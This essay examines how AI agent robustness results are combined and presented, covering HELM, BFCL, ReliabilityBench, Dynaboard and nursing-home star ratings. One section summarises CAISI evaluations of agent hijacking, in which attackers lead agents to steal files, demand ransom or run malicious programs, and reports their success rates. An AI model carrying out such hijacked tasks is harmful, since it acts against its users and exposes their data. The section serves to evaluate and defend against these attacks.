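Some of the floors in the draft allow no failures. For example, the coding agent must attempt no catastrophic action "during the run". Such a floor gets harder to pass with more runs. An agent that attempts a catastrophic action in 0.1 per cent of runs has a 90 per cent chance of passing 100 runs but only a 37 per cent chance of passing 1,000, so a bank that wants a profile has an incentive to test less. Specifying the number of runs along with the floor would fix this, but Hsu and colleagues list the right number of repetitions as an open question.

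Judging errors make zero-tolerance floors even harder to apply. The Princeton researchers use a language model to look for violations. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean runs, a faultless agent would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 runs unflagged. The highest compliance score on the Princeton dashboard is 0.99, so a floor that allowed no violations would reject all 15 agents, and someone would have to review the flagged runs to find out which rejections were deserved.

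This work has to be repeated, because in the draft's examples a profile lasts only one month or until the bank makes a material change to the model, tools or controls. Agents that share a platform can rely on a single assessment of its controls, which saves some work, but that assessment covers only containment and doesn't measure how well any agent does its job.

### Justifying the thresholds

With floors, no one has to decide how many points of prompt robustness are worth one point of fault robustness, but someone still has to decide how much of each is enough. Hsu and colleagues require boundary detection "above the mandatory threshold" but don't suggest a number, and they leave banks and their regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable.

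One way to set a threshold is to work back from the harm a bank can accept. Suppose a payment agent handles 10,000 requests a month and each undetected error costs £500. If the bank can tolerate losses of £5,000 a month, it can accept ten errors, or a rate of 0.1 per cent. Showing that the agent meets this would take about 3,000 runs without an error. A regulator might choose a different figure because customers bear some of the loss. The calculation lets both sides dispute specific assumptions, which they could not do with a round number such as 95 per cent.

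Even an agreed threshold leaves borderline cases. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent success under timeouts, tested on 100 independent tasks. An agent with a true rate of 55 per cent would fail about one time in seven, and one with a true rate of 45 per cent would pass nearly one time in five. A bank that wanted 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 50 per cent would have to require a measured score of about 58 per cent. That protects customers but rejects more agents whose true rate is above 50 per cent.

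Some thresholds are too strict to test in this way. The Princeton paper cites an industrial standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 runs without such a failure to demonstrate. For the worst outcomes, it is more practical to make the actions that cause them impossible. Hsu and colleagues include controls that do this, such as giving the agent read-only access to data or leaving out a dangerous tool. Testers can then check whether the control works, which is usually easier than estimating how often the agent would misbehave without it.

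Floors also give little information about agents that pass. If 40 agents meet every floor, a buyer still has to choose among them, and a developer gets no credit for improving an agent that already passes. The profile's separate results could help the buyer choose, but Hsu and colleagues warn that results from a bank's own environment don't allow comparisons with other banks. The profile includes comparative grades only when an independent assessor has tested the agents in a shared environment with hidden scenarios. Hsu and colleagues have not yet reported a trial of the profile with real banks, so it is unknown how often floors would block good agents in practice.

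The two approaches overlap. The Princeton researchers also suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into regular use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. An organisation could apply minimums first and then use the overall score to rank the remaining agents.

### Results as a surface

*ReliabilityBench* uses a third format, a *reliability surface* $R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda)$ that gives a success rate for each combination of conditions. The variable $k$ is the number of repeated runs that must all succeed, $\varepsilon$ is how heavily the tester alters the instructions, and $\lambda$ is the intensity of tool faults. With a complete surface, an operator could look up the conditions closest to their own, including combinations such as vague requests with unreliable tools. The three Princeton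 ratios can't show the effect of such combinations because each measures one disturbance at a time.

The published surface covers only a small part of that range. It includes two runs per task, three levels of altered instructions (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and two levels of faults (0 and 0.2). The tests used 20 tasks, two older models and two agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Reflexion also reviews its failures and tries to correct them.

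With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9 per cent on the original instructions to 88.1 per cent on the most heavily altered ones. Faults lowered the success rate by 7.5 percentage points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. This difference suggests that ReAct, the simpler design, copes better with faults, but it could be due to chance.

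The study also tested types of fault separately, with 80 runs each. It identifies rate limits, where a server temporarily refuses further requests, as the most damaging. That conclusion rests on five failures, compared with one for timeouts, two for partial responses and three for a mixture.

One percentage on the published surface looks wrong. A caption gives 96.88 per cent as the result with no disturbance, but no whole number of successes in the 80 runs at that point produces this percentage, so the undisturbed result must be different. The percentage does match 155 successes in the 160 runs with original instructions, half of which included faults.

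*ReliabilityBench* also reduces the surface to a single number, the *surface volume*, defined as the integral of the success rate over all three axes, with both kinds of disturbance running from 0 to 1. It reports volumes of 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. These can't be that integral, because the tests only covered disturbance levels up to 0.2, so they are presumably averages over the tested conditions. With 240 runs per design, the gap of 0.025 could also be due to chance.

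An average of this kind also has weights, which depend on the conditions the tester includes. On the published grid, half of the combinations have faults and one in six has no disturbance of either kind. Adding a second level of faults would raise the share with faults to two thirds. Expanding the grid to four levels of each disturbance, with eight runs of each of the 20 tasks in each combination, would take 2,560 runs per agent instead of 240.

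*ReliabilityBench* also defines a critical threshold, the point on the surface where success drops below an acceptable level. A bank that needed 90 per cent success could use the threshold to find how many faults an agent can tolerate before a person has to take over, and include that limit in the agent's profile.

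## HELM, BFCL and a government evaluation: which results are shown first

Hsu and colleagues designed their profile for one bank's own use, but many people see test results only on a public leaderboard. The people who run a leaderboard decide which score to sort it by, which results get a column, and which tests to stop running. Stanford University's HELM ranked models separately on robustness in 2022, but its next general leaderboard did not include robustness. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which scores models on calling tools, added a format sensitivity test in its fourth version, but that test does not seem to count towards the overall score.

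### How HELM measured robustness

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM and tested 30 models on 16 core *scenarios*, such as answering questions about stories or deciding whether a film review is positive. The models answered text prompts without using tools. HELM measured seven aspects of performance, including accuracy, robustness and fairness.

To measure robustness, the researchers made small changes to each question, such as misspelling words or changing capital letters, that left the correct answer the same. They took the model's worst result across the altered versions of each question, then averaged these worst results over all $N$ questions:

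$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{t}\ s(x_i^{t})$$

Here $x_i^{t}$ is version $t$ of question $i$, and $s$ is the score for the model's answer.

Suppose a model can answer 100 questions, but misspellings make it fail on 10 of them and changed capitalisation makes it fail on a different 10. A breakdown would show 90 per cent for each kind of change. HELM's measure gives 80 per cent, because the model fails on 20 questions under one change or the other. That score doesn't show which change caused the failures, and adding more versions of a question can lower it but never raise it.

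The measure especially penalises models that guess. With two possible answers, a model that guesses afresh each time gets 50 per cent on a single version but only 12.5 per cent on the worst of three. This may partly explain the results for OPT, a model from Meta, on a test of whether online comments are toxic. Its accuracy fell from 51.3 to 8.8 per cent on comments that mention Black people, and from 50.8 to 24.3 per cent on comments that mention White people. Both starting figures are close to chance, so OPT had little ability to lose. The gap between 8.8 and 24.3 per cent still suggests that small changes altered its answers more often when the comments mentioned Black people.

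HELM's robustness measure excluded summarisation, because it is hard to specify how a small edit should change the ideal summary. It also excluded attacks tailored to a particular model, which would have taken too many queries.

### How a win rate produces a ranking

HELM turned its results into rankings with a *mean win rate*, the fraction of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins, averaged over the scenarios. With $M$ models and $S$ scenarios, the win rate of model $i$ is

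$$W_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[x_{is} > x_{js}]$$

where $x_{is}$ is its score on scenario $s$, and the bracket counts as 1 if it beats model $j$ and 0 otherwise.

The 2022 paper gave separate win rates for accuracy, robustness and most of the other measures. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on both accuracy and robustness, but the two rankings differed lower down. BLOOM ranked notably higher on robustness than on accuracy, and OPT and GLM roughly swapped places.

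Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain in *HELM Lite* why they kept the win rate for a smaller successor to HELM. HELM's scenarios use different metrics, such as exact match and word overlap, and the team considered averaging them dubious. A win rate avoids this problem because it depends only on which model did better in each scenario. They acknowledge that a win rate means nothing in isolation, since it changes with the other models in the comparison.

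This dependence can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.63 | – | 0.44 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | 0.11 |

If the leaderboard contains only A and B, A wins two of the three scenarios and ranks first. Adding C and D puts B first, although the scores of A and B don't change. On the first two scenarios, C and D score below both A and B. On the third, they score below B but above A, so B now beats three models and A beats none. When there are no ties, ranking by win rate gives the same order as the Borda rule, which is why they share this weakness.

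Like pairwise majority, a win rate also ignores the size of each lead, so a small change in one score can alter the ranking.

In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) cite both problems as reasons for replacing the win rate with the mean score. Their mean combines four accuracy figures with a dialogue quality rating rescaled from 1–10 to 0–1. HELM Lite had avoided this kind of averaging, but with it, adding a model no longer changes the other models' scores. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* leaderboard (December 2025) also reports mean scores.

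### What the default order leaves out

HELM Capabilities ranks 22 models by their mean score over five scenarios. Gemini 2.0 Flash comes first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, although other models did best on four of the five scenarios. Claude led on general knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Palmyra-X-004, the best model at following instructions, ranks ninth, so a reader looking for that ability might miss it.

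The order at the top is also fragile. The top two models' means across five scenarios differ by 0.005, which is equivalent to a gap of 0.025 in one scenario. Xu and colleagues attribute Gemini's first place mainly to its high score on competition mathematics, where about 25 fewer correct answers out of 1,000 would have put the two models level. If the two models' results were unrelated, the standard error of the gap in the mean could be as high as about 0.012, more than twice the gap.

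*VHELM* (2024), which tests models that take both images and text, puts the mean win rate in the first results column of its main table. The breakdown by aspect is in nine appendix tables, so readers see the ranking first and have to look for the reasons behind it.

### Why HELM dropped the robustness column

HELM Lite stopped running the altered questions, so its readers can't recover a robustness score by re-sorting the table. HELM Capabilities has no robustness measure among its five scenarios either. Liang and colleagues explain that their simple measures of robustness and fairness had correlated well with accuracy. They also wanted a lighter benchmark. The original evaluation had taken more than 17 million queries, and HELM Lite also cut the runs per scenario from three to one.

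The argument is reasonable if the purpose is to rank models, because a second measure that puts them in nearly the same order adds little to the ranking. But a strong correlation across 30 models can still have exceptions, and the 2022 results contain a large one. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate at answering questions about stories, with 72.6 per cent. Small changes to the questions reduced its accuracy to 38.9 per cent. A leaderboard without the robustness column would not have shown this drop to users who chose the model for its accuracy.

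The correlation may also depend on the test. The 2022 researchers believed that the close relation between accuracy and robustness came partly from how they measured robustness. They made mild changes to questions and scored the answers as they did for accuracy. Their finding is therefore weak support for leaving out other kinds of disturbance, such as a tool that returns wrong data.

HELM's prompt experiments found much larger effects than those in its robustness column. On a set of elementary science questions, OPT scored 58.6 per cent and an early Anthropic model 55.8 when each possible answer went into a separate prompt, with a correction for how likely the answer was by itself. When all the answers appeared together in one prompt, OPT scored 30.9 per cent and the Anthropic model 69.6. The change of format reversed their order and widened the gap from about 3 points to nearly 39. The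 researchers reported this in a separate analysis of prompts, for only some of the models, and it did not affect the robustness ranking.

Stanford has since scaled back its work on HELM. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the software has no fixed release schedule and the maintainers no longer actively support research collaborations.

### Tests that do not count towards the BFCL score

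The Berkeley project Gorilla runs BFCL. Its software guide, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists three additions in version 4: web search, memory and format sensitivity. According to the guide, one file of overall scores updates the leaderboard, while more detailed results go into separate files.

The guide doesn't state the weights. EvalScope, a separate testing toolkit that includes BFCL, gives this formula for version 4:

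$$C = 0.40\,s_{agentic} + 0.30\,s_{multi} + 0.10\,s_{live} + 0.10\,s_{nonlive} + 0.10\,s_{halluc}$$

BFCL's agentic part tests web search and memory, and its multi-turn part tests conversations with several exchanges. The live and non-live parts test single requests; companies and open-source users contributed the live ones. The hallucination part checks whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none of the available tools fits the request.

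The formula has no term for format sensitivity, so by EvalScope's account a model can do badly on it without lowering its overall score. Suppose model P has an overall score of 0.70 and model Q has 0.68. With a different prompt format, P drops to 0.50 and Q only to 0.66. The leaderboard would put P first, but a company whose software uses the second format should choose Q. Even giving the second result a weight of 10 per cent would leave P ahead, by 0.680 to 0.678. The weight would have to be more than about 11 per cent to put Q first.

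Leaving format sensitivity out of the ranking is defensible if the column measures only how much a model's results vary, because a model that fails in every format would look perfectly consistent. The organisers could instead run the existing tests in several formats and use the average or worst result, as HELM did for altered questions. Format would then affect the ranking without a separate consistency score, but each added format would require another run of the tests.

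Some disturbances affect BFCL's overall score because they are part of the multi-turn tests. The multi-turn group consists of a base test, one with a missing function, one with a missing parameter and one with a long context. If the four tests share the group's weight equally, each counts for 7.5 per cent of the overall score. A model that did 40 points worse when a function was missing would then lose 3 points overall.

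EvalScope also runs a test called *live relevance*, which doesn't count toward the final score. It checks whether a model makes a call when a suitable tool is available. Tests in which no tool is suitable do count. If they make up the whole hallucination part of the score, a model that never called any tool would earn all 10 points there, although it would fail most of the other tests.

Missing results can also lower the overall score considerably. A tester needs a key from an outside search service to run the web-search tests. If a tester skips a category, BFCL's software marks it as "N/A" in the detailed results but counts it as zero in the overall score. Under EvalScope's weights, a model that scored 0.70 on every other part would get an overall score of 0.42 if the tester skipped the agentic tests. A reader who saw only the overall score could mistake the missing tests for poor performance.

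### An average of 57 per cent

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported tests of *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker gets an agent to carry out a harmful task. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the institute's technical staff advise testers to look at the attack success rate for each harmful task as well as the average. Lower rates are better for the user.

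The five example tasks range from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but the rate was much higher on some tasks and much lower on others.

The harm also varied between tasks. CAISI warns that the risk of data theft shouldn't be ignored even when its success rate is low, because a single success can do so much damage. CAISI was also concerned about running a malicious program, which had both a high success rate and serious consequences.

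The institute's staff also repeated each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so the average must combine attacks that usually worked with others that rarely or never did. Repetition matters most for attacks that rarely work. An attack with a 3 per cent success rate has about a 53 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. A leaderboard that reports only single attempts would make such a weakness look minor.

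About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. It reported that at least one attack succeeded against every model, but that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. That number is more useful to a buyer than the fact that every model failed at least once.

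These differences did not consistently follow the models' general capability, so a high capability score would not reliably identify the models that resist hijacking. This limits how far HELM Lite's reason for dropping robustness applies. The results are compatible with the correlation HELM found earlier, because the 2022 measure used harmless changes such as misspellings, while the competitors were looking for weaknesses.

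The competition post compares models and does not add to the earlier advice on reporting. In January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents.

### When the test itself changes

A new version of a benchmark can change a model's position even if the model stays the same. Web search and memory, which make up 40 per cent of BFCL's version 4 score in EvalScope's formula, were new in that version. Imagine two models with these results:

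| Model | All older tests | New agentic tests | Score without agentic tests | Version 4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The change moves the lead from X to Y. Each model's result is the same across all the older tests, so this holds however the previous version weighted them. Someone comparing X's two scores would think it had become 16 points worse, although only the test had changed.

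The new weights may still suit buyers better, since a buyer who wants an agent to search the web has good reason to prefer Y. A benchmark that never added harder tests would also eventually stop distinguishing good models. The comparison over time fails only if readers compare scores from different versions. Organisers can reduce the problem by testing a few of the same models under both versions and publishing both results. Clear labels would also help. The guide in a March 2026 BFCL software release describes version 4 but still gives example result files with "v3" in their names.

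HELM's change of ranking method makes the scores even harder to compare. In 2022, text-davinci-002 won more than 90 per cent of its comparisons on accuracy. In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash led HELM Capabilities with an average score of 0.679 on different tests. Because the two figures measure different things, the lower one is not evidence that models got worse. Win rates can also change within a single version whenever the organisers add models, so anyone quoting one needs to give its date.

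CAISI's hijacking tests show how much a model's result can depend on the attacks used. CAISI staff repaired faults in AgentDojo, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich, and added tasks covering three more kinds of harm. With the UK AI Security Institute, they also developed new attacks against Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tried them on user tasks they had set aside. The strongest attack in the original benchmark had succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81 per cent. If another developer's model had faced only the original attacks, and the strongest had succeeded 20 per cent of the time, a table that mixed the two sets of results would have made that model look about four times as safe as Claude, although Claude had done better on the attacks both models faced.

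## Nursing-home stars and AI benchmarks: what readers do with one score or many

A leaderboard's operator decides which results come first, but that choice matters only if it changes what readers do. American nursing homes provide some of the best evidence on this. From 2002 the US government published separate clinical measures for each home. In December 2008 it added an overall rating of one to five stars, based on much the same information, which allowed economists to measure whether people then chose homes differently.

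### How a home gets its stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency for public health insurance, publishes the ratings on a website called Nursing Home Compare. By 2008 the site listed 19 clinical measures, such as the share of residents with pressure ulcers, along with staffing levels and the violations that inspectors had found. Perraillon, Konetzka and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer Response To Composite Ratings Of Nursing Home Quality*, explain how CMS condensed this information into stars. Each home gets a rating in three areas:

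- *Inspections.* State inspectors visit about once a year without warning, and each violation costs points according to how serious and widespread it is. In each state, the best 10 per cent of homes get five stars and the worst 20 per cent get one. The rest are split equally between two, three and four.
- *Staffing.* Homes report their own staffing hours for the two weeks before an inspection, and CMS adjusts these for how much care the residents need.
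- *Quality measures.* CMS combines ten of the clinical measures, which come from the homes' own records.

CMS starts with the home's inspection rating. It adds a star if the staffing rating is four or five stars and higher than the inspection rating, and subtracts one if the staffing rating is one star. It then adds a star for a five-star quality rating or subtracts one for a one-star quality rating. A home with one inspection star can gain at most one star in total from these adjustments. The table applies these rules to three invented homes.

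| Home | Inspection | Staffing | Quality measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Home A has the highest overall rating, although inspectors rated both of the others higher. Its two extra stars come from figures it reported itself, and CMS did little to check such figures. Under the rule, many differences also have no effect on the overall rating. If B's staffing rating fell from three stars to two, its overall rating would stay the same, but a fall to one would lower it by one star.

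### How the stars changed admissions

The separate measures had done little to influence which nursing homes people chose. Perraillon and colleagues cite one study that found no meaningful effect on homes' market share and another that found a small effect.

Werner, Konetzka and Polsky (2016) compared admissions before and after the stars appeared, using data from 2005 to 2010. To allow for what people already knew about the homes, they calculated the stars each home would have had in the earlier years. One-star homes lost 8 per cent of their market share and five-star homes gained 6.4 per cent, so a one-star home with 10 per cent of its local market would have dropped to 9.2 per cent. LDI, a health economics institute where two of the researchers are fellows, reports only small changes for homes with two, three or four stars. CMS introduced the stars everywhere at once, so the researchers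 had no unrated homes for comparison.

Perraillon and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing homes within 3 percentile points of each star cutoff. For example, a home just inside the best 10 per cent in its state got five inspection stars, while a nearly identical home just outside got four. They counted new admissions to these homes in the first half of 2008 and the first half of 2009. Which side of a cutoff a home landed on was close to random, because CMS had not yet published the formula and each home's position depended on all the others in its state.

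Their main sample contains the roughly 60 per cent of homes whose overall rating matched their inspection rating. The table shows how much an extra star changed admissions.

| Extra star | Main sample | Main sample, homes under 95% full | All homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one to two | −0.7% | −3.1% | −0.5% |
| From two to three | +3.6% | +7.1% | +1.6% |
| From three to four | +4.7% | +4.9% | +1.8% |
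| From four to five | +2.1% | +4.5% | +1.0% |

For a home with 180 admissions a year, a gain of 5 per cent is nine more residents. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. When Perraillon and colleagues widened the comparison to homes within 6 percentile points of a cutoff, the effects of a third and a fourth star both fell to within 1 per cent of zero. Narrower comparisons are more trustworthy because the homes in them are more similar, but they rest on fewer homes.

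These results are good evidence that people respond to a composite score, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to better homes. The homes on either side of a cutoff had almost the same inspection scores, and the violations behind those scores were already public. Those details gave people little reason to prefer one home to the other, so the extra admissions must be a response to the star itself. A leaderboard that turns scores into ranks or grades can have the same effect by making trivial differences look meaningful.

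The response also depended on who was choosing. A second star brought no extra admissions, perhaps because the lowest-rated homes have more residents on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. These residents may have less access to the website and fewer good homes nearby. In *Nursing Home 5-Star Rating System Exacerbates Disparities In Quality, By Payer Source*, Konetzka, Grabowski and colleagues (2015) found that people with both Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance for older people, were much less likely than others to choose the highest-rated homes.

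Star ratings made less difference when CMS later gave them to agencies that provide nursing at home. According to *Potentially More Out of Reach*, the share of patients using high-quality agencies rose only from 47.2 to 47.7 per cent.

### What happened to the self-reported ratings

Extra stars are worth money to a nursing home, and two of the three ratings, quality measures and staffing, were based on figures the home reported itself. In *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) looked for signs of inflation in the ratings of 1,219 California homes. Between 2009 and 2013, the share with four or five stars overall rose from 35 to 55 per cent, and the share with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 to 60 per cent. Staffing ratings also rose, while inspection ratings stayed flat.

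Inspection ratings could not have risen overall, so this contrast does not prove inflation. CMS awards them by fixed percentiles within each state, with about one home in five getting a single star, so California's inspection ratings would have looked the same even if every home there had improved.

Comparisons between homes are more informative. Within a given year, homes' inspection ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with their self-reported ratings. High self-reported ratings did not predict better inspections the next year either. Han and colleagues also found that homes with the same inspection rating had similar state records of patients' complaints, whether or not they had gained extra stars from their own figures. This suggests that the extra stars carried little information about care, although some of the complaints also count towards the inspection rating, so the two are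 partly bound to agree.

Han and colleagues estimate that about 6 per cent of the homes they considered suspect had probably inflated their figures. That is far too few to explain the whole rise, so much of it may reflect better care or more careful record-keeping. Homes did have a financial reason to cheat, since those with three stars made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day and those with five made $16.88, though five-star homes may earn more for other reasons. 125 homes rose from three inspection stars to five overall, while four fell from five to three.

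Home health agencies showed a similar gap. *Claims-Based vs Agency-Reported Patient Outcomes Among Home Health Agencies, 2013-2019* compares agencies' self-reported results with hospital stays recorded in insurance claims. The reported share of patients whose walking improved was rising by 3.0 percentage points a year before star ratings were introduced, jumped by 3.3 points when they arrived, and then rose by 2.4 points a year. Hospital stays did not fall. Because the reported share was already rising, the ratings can explain at most the jump.

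One remedy is to use records that are harder to adjust. CMS announced that it would add payroll data to the staffing reports, so that they would show whom a home had paid rather than rely on the home's own two-week count. The study by Han and colleagues ends in 2013, before this change, so it can't show whether staffing ratings fell as a result. Han and colleagues expected the rating system to remain open to manipulation because it still relied heavily on self-reported data.

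Even the inspection rating, the independent part of the overall rating, combines results that differ. *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores* separates the results of routine visits from those of complaint investigations. The combined inspection rating followed the routine visits closely but often differed from the complaint results. A family that opened the three-part breakdown would not have seen this difference.

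### Experiments with simpler displays

Researchers have also tested displays directly. In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), Peters and colleagues report three experiments on choosing a hospital. According to a 2006 conference summary by Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, they recruited 303 working-age adults with different levels of education. Participants saw information about the quality of several hospitals, chose one, and answered questions that tested their understanding. People, especially those less comfortable with numbers, understood more and chose better when the format took less effort to read and made the meaning of the important figures clearer.

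These experiments support simpler displays, but not necessarily a single score. A breakdown that marks weak results and leaves out unimportant ones is also easier to read.

The number of figures on a page can influence a choice by itself. In Healthcare Innovation's *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer*, a health insurance researcher said that people were 14 per cent more likely to choose a good-value plan when they saw one summary of its costs instead of five separate cost figures. The researcher explained that people who see five figures infer that cost matters more. A robustness table with four columns for tool output and one for server faults could similarly lead readers to give tool output more weight, even if nobody intended it.

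Many readers never look at the breakdown. Perraillon and colleagues cite a study of health report cards in which most visitors looked at the summary page but did not open the detailed pages.

### How AI practitioners use benchmarks

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use AI benchmarks. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included engineers, professors, a nurse and a venture capitalist.

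All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a low score influenced decisions more than a high one. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Outside academic research, a good result rarely settled a decision. One software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark. People in product and policy roles wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular job, and they couldn't learn that from a comparison with another model. Many were building their own tests, and others relied on having people try the model.

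Interviewees had uses for both an overall score and a breakdown. Hardy and colleagues sorted interview passages by topic. Eighteen were about comparing models, 16 about finding a model's weaknesses, and only three about deciding whether to use a model for a task. One research scientist said colleagues had noticed that a new version did worse on one measure and had traced the cause to a mistake.

The same scientist's team rarely reported a single number, because one result often improves as another gets worse. This annoyed developers, who wanted a single number they could improve. The scientist resisted partly because of Goodhart's law, and told them, "there's no final number".

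The interviews can't show how common any of these habits are. Hardy and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks, referrals and social media, and few participants had decided against using benchmarks. Interviewees may also have described their decisions as more careful than they were. The interviews took place in September 2024 and covered AI benchmarks in general, not the robustness of agents.

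### Letting readers choose the weights

If readers have different needs, a leaderboard can let them set the weight of each measure. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) does this for language models. It measures performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and re-ranks the models as the user changes the weights. It also runs every model on its own servers, so developers cannot report their own results.

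The measures have different units, so Dynaboard first converts them all into points of performance. It lists the models in order of performance and, for each other measure $m$, calculates the average size of the change in $m$ per point of performance between neighbouring models. This gives an exchange rate, $x_m$. If a point of performance goes with 0.5 gigabytes of memory on average, then saving a gigabyte is worth 2 points. The overall score is

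$$D = \sum_m w_m\,\frac{m}{x_m}$$

where $w_m$ is the weight and the exchange rate for performance is 1. By default, performance has half of the weight and the other four measures have an eighth each.

In one example, the models judge whether a text is positive or negative. With the default weights, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and T5 lead. When Ma and colleagues gave more weight to speed and memory, FastText, a much smaller model, replaced T5 in third place. An engineer who needs a model for a small device would find the second ranking more useful.

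The same example shows a problem that user-set weights can't solve. One entry ignores the text and always gives the most common answer.

| Model | Performance | Robustness | Default overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 65.82 | 57.39 |
| Always the same answer | 35.93 | 100.00 | 57.94 |

Dynaboard measures robustness by whether a model's answer changes when the tester adds typing errors or rewords the text. A model that ignores the text never changes its answer, so it scores 100 on robustness and ranks above FastText. The problem gets worse when a user gives robustness more weight. By the published figures, a point of performance is worth about 1.09 points of robustness. If a user weighted only those two measures, this model would overtake DeBERTa once robustness had more than about two thirds of the weight. ToolRobustBench avoids this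 problem by counting successes.

Adjustable weights also make scores harder to quote. Ma and colleagues ask anyone who reports a score to state the weights, the model's rank and the other models' scores. Adding new models also changes existing scores, because it alters the exchange rates.

Ma and colleagues leave users' preferences to future research, so their paper doesn't show how many people would change the default weights. The nursing-home evidence suggests that many would not, since most readers of report cards read no further than the summary. If so, the organiser's default would still determine the ranking that most people see, as the default sort order does on other leaderboards.

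### What carries over to choosing an agent

A family choosing a nursing home may have only a few days, can't try the home first, and will find it hard to move a frail relative later. A company choosing an AI agent can test several on its own tasks and switch if the first choice disappoints. Its engineers are also used to tables of numbers, so they probably gain less from simpler displays than the participants who struggled with numbers in the hospital experiments. The 8 per cent loss for one-star homes therefore doesn't predict how much an agent's developer would lose from a low rank.

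The difference is smaller than it seems, because professionals also help to choose nursing homes. Perraillon and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which 28 per cent of the hospital staff who arrange patients' discharge used Nursing Home Compare, and their own admissions data can't separate these professionals' choices from those of families. Some buyers of agents also lack expertise. A small firm without engineers may rely on a public ranking much as a family does.

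Expert buyers also have to decide which agents to test. A company that can try only three of forty agents will probably use public results to pick them, so an agent with a low composite score may never get a trial. This fits the interviews, in which low scores ruled models out but high scores did not guarantee their use. A company's own tests therefore can't correct every mistake in the ranking, because they don't include the agents it excluded for low scores.

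The findings on self-reporting probably carry over best, since they depend on the incentives of whoever supplies the data, not the reader's expertise. Agent developers often run benchmarks on their own models and publish the results. Like nursing homes, they have an incentive to improve whichever figures they control, and the reward grows with the number of buyers who use the composite score. Independent testing, as on Dynaboard, prevents developers from misreporting results, but they can still train their models for the test.

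None of these studies had people choose an agent using a composite robustness score or a breakdown, so they support only a guess about how the format affects such buyers. To test this directly, researchers could describe a company with unreliable servers, randomly show each participant one overall score, separate results for each perturbation family, or both, and count how many choose the agent that does best in those conditions. If the better format raised correct choices from 50 to 60 per cent, each group would need about 390 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than Peters and colleagues recruited for all three of their hospital experiments, and professional buyers of agents would be harder to find. A second version could let participants run a few tests of their own before choosing, to show whether testing makes up for a poor display.
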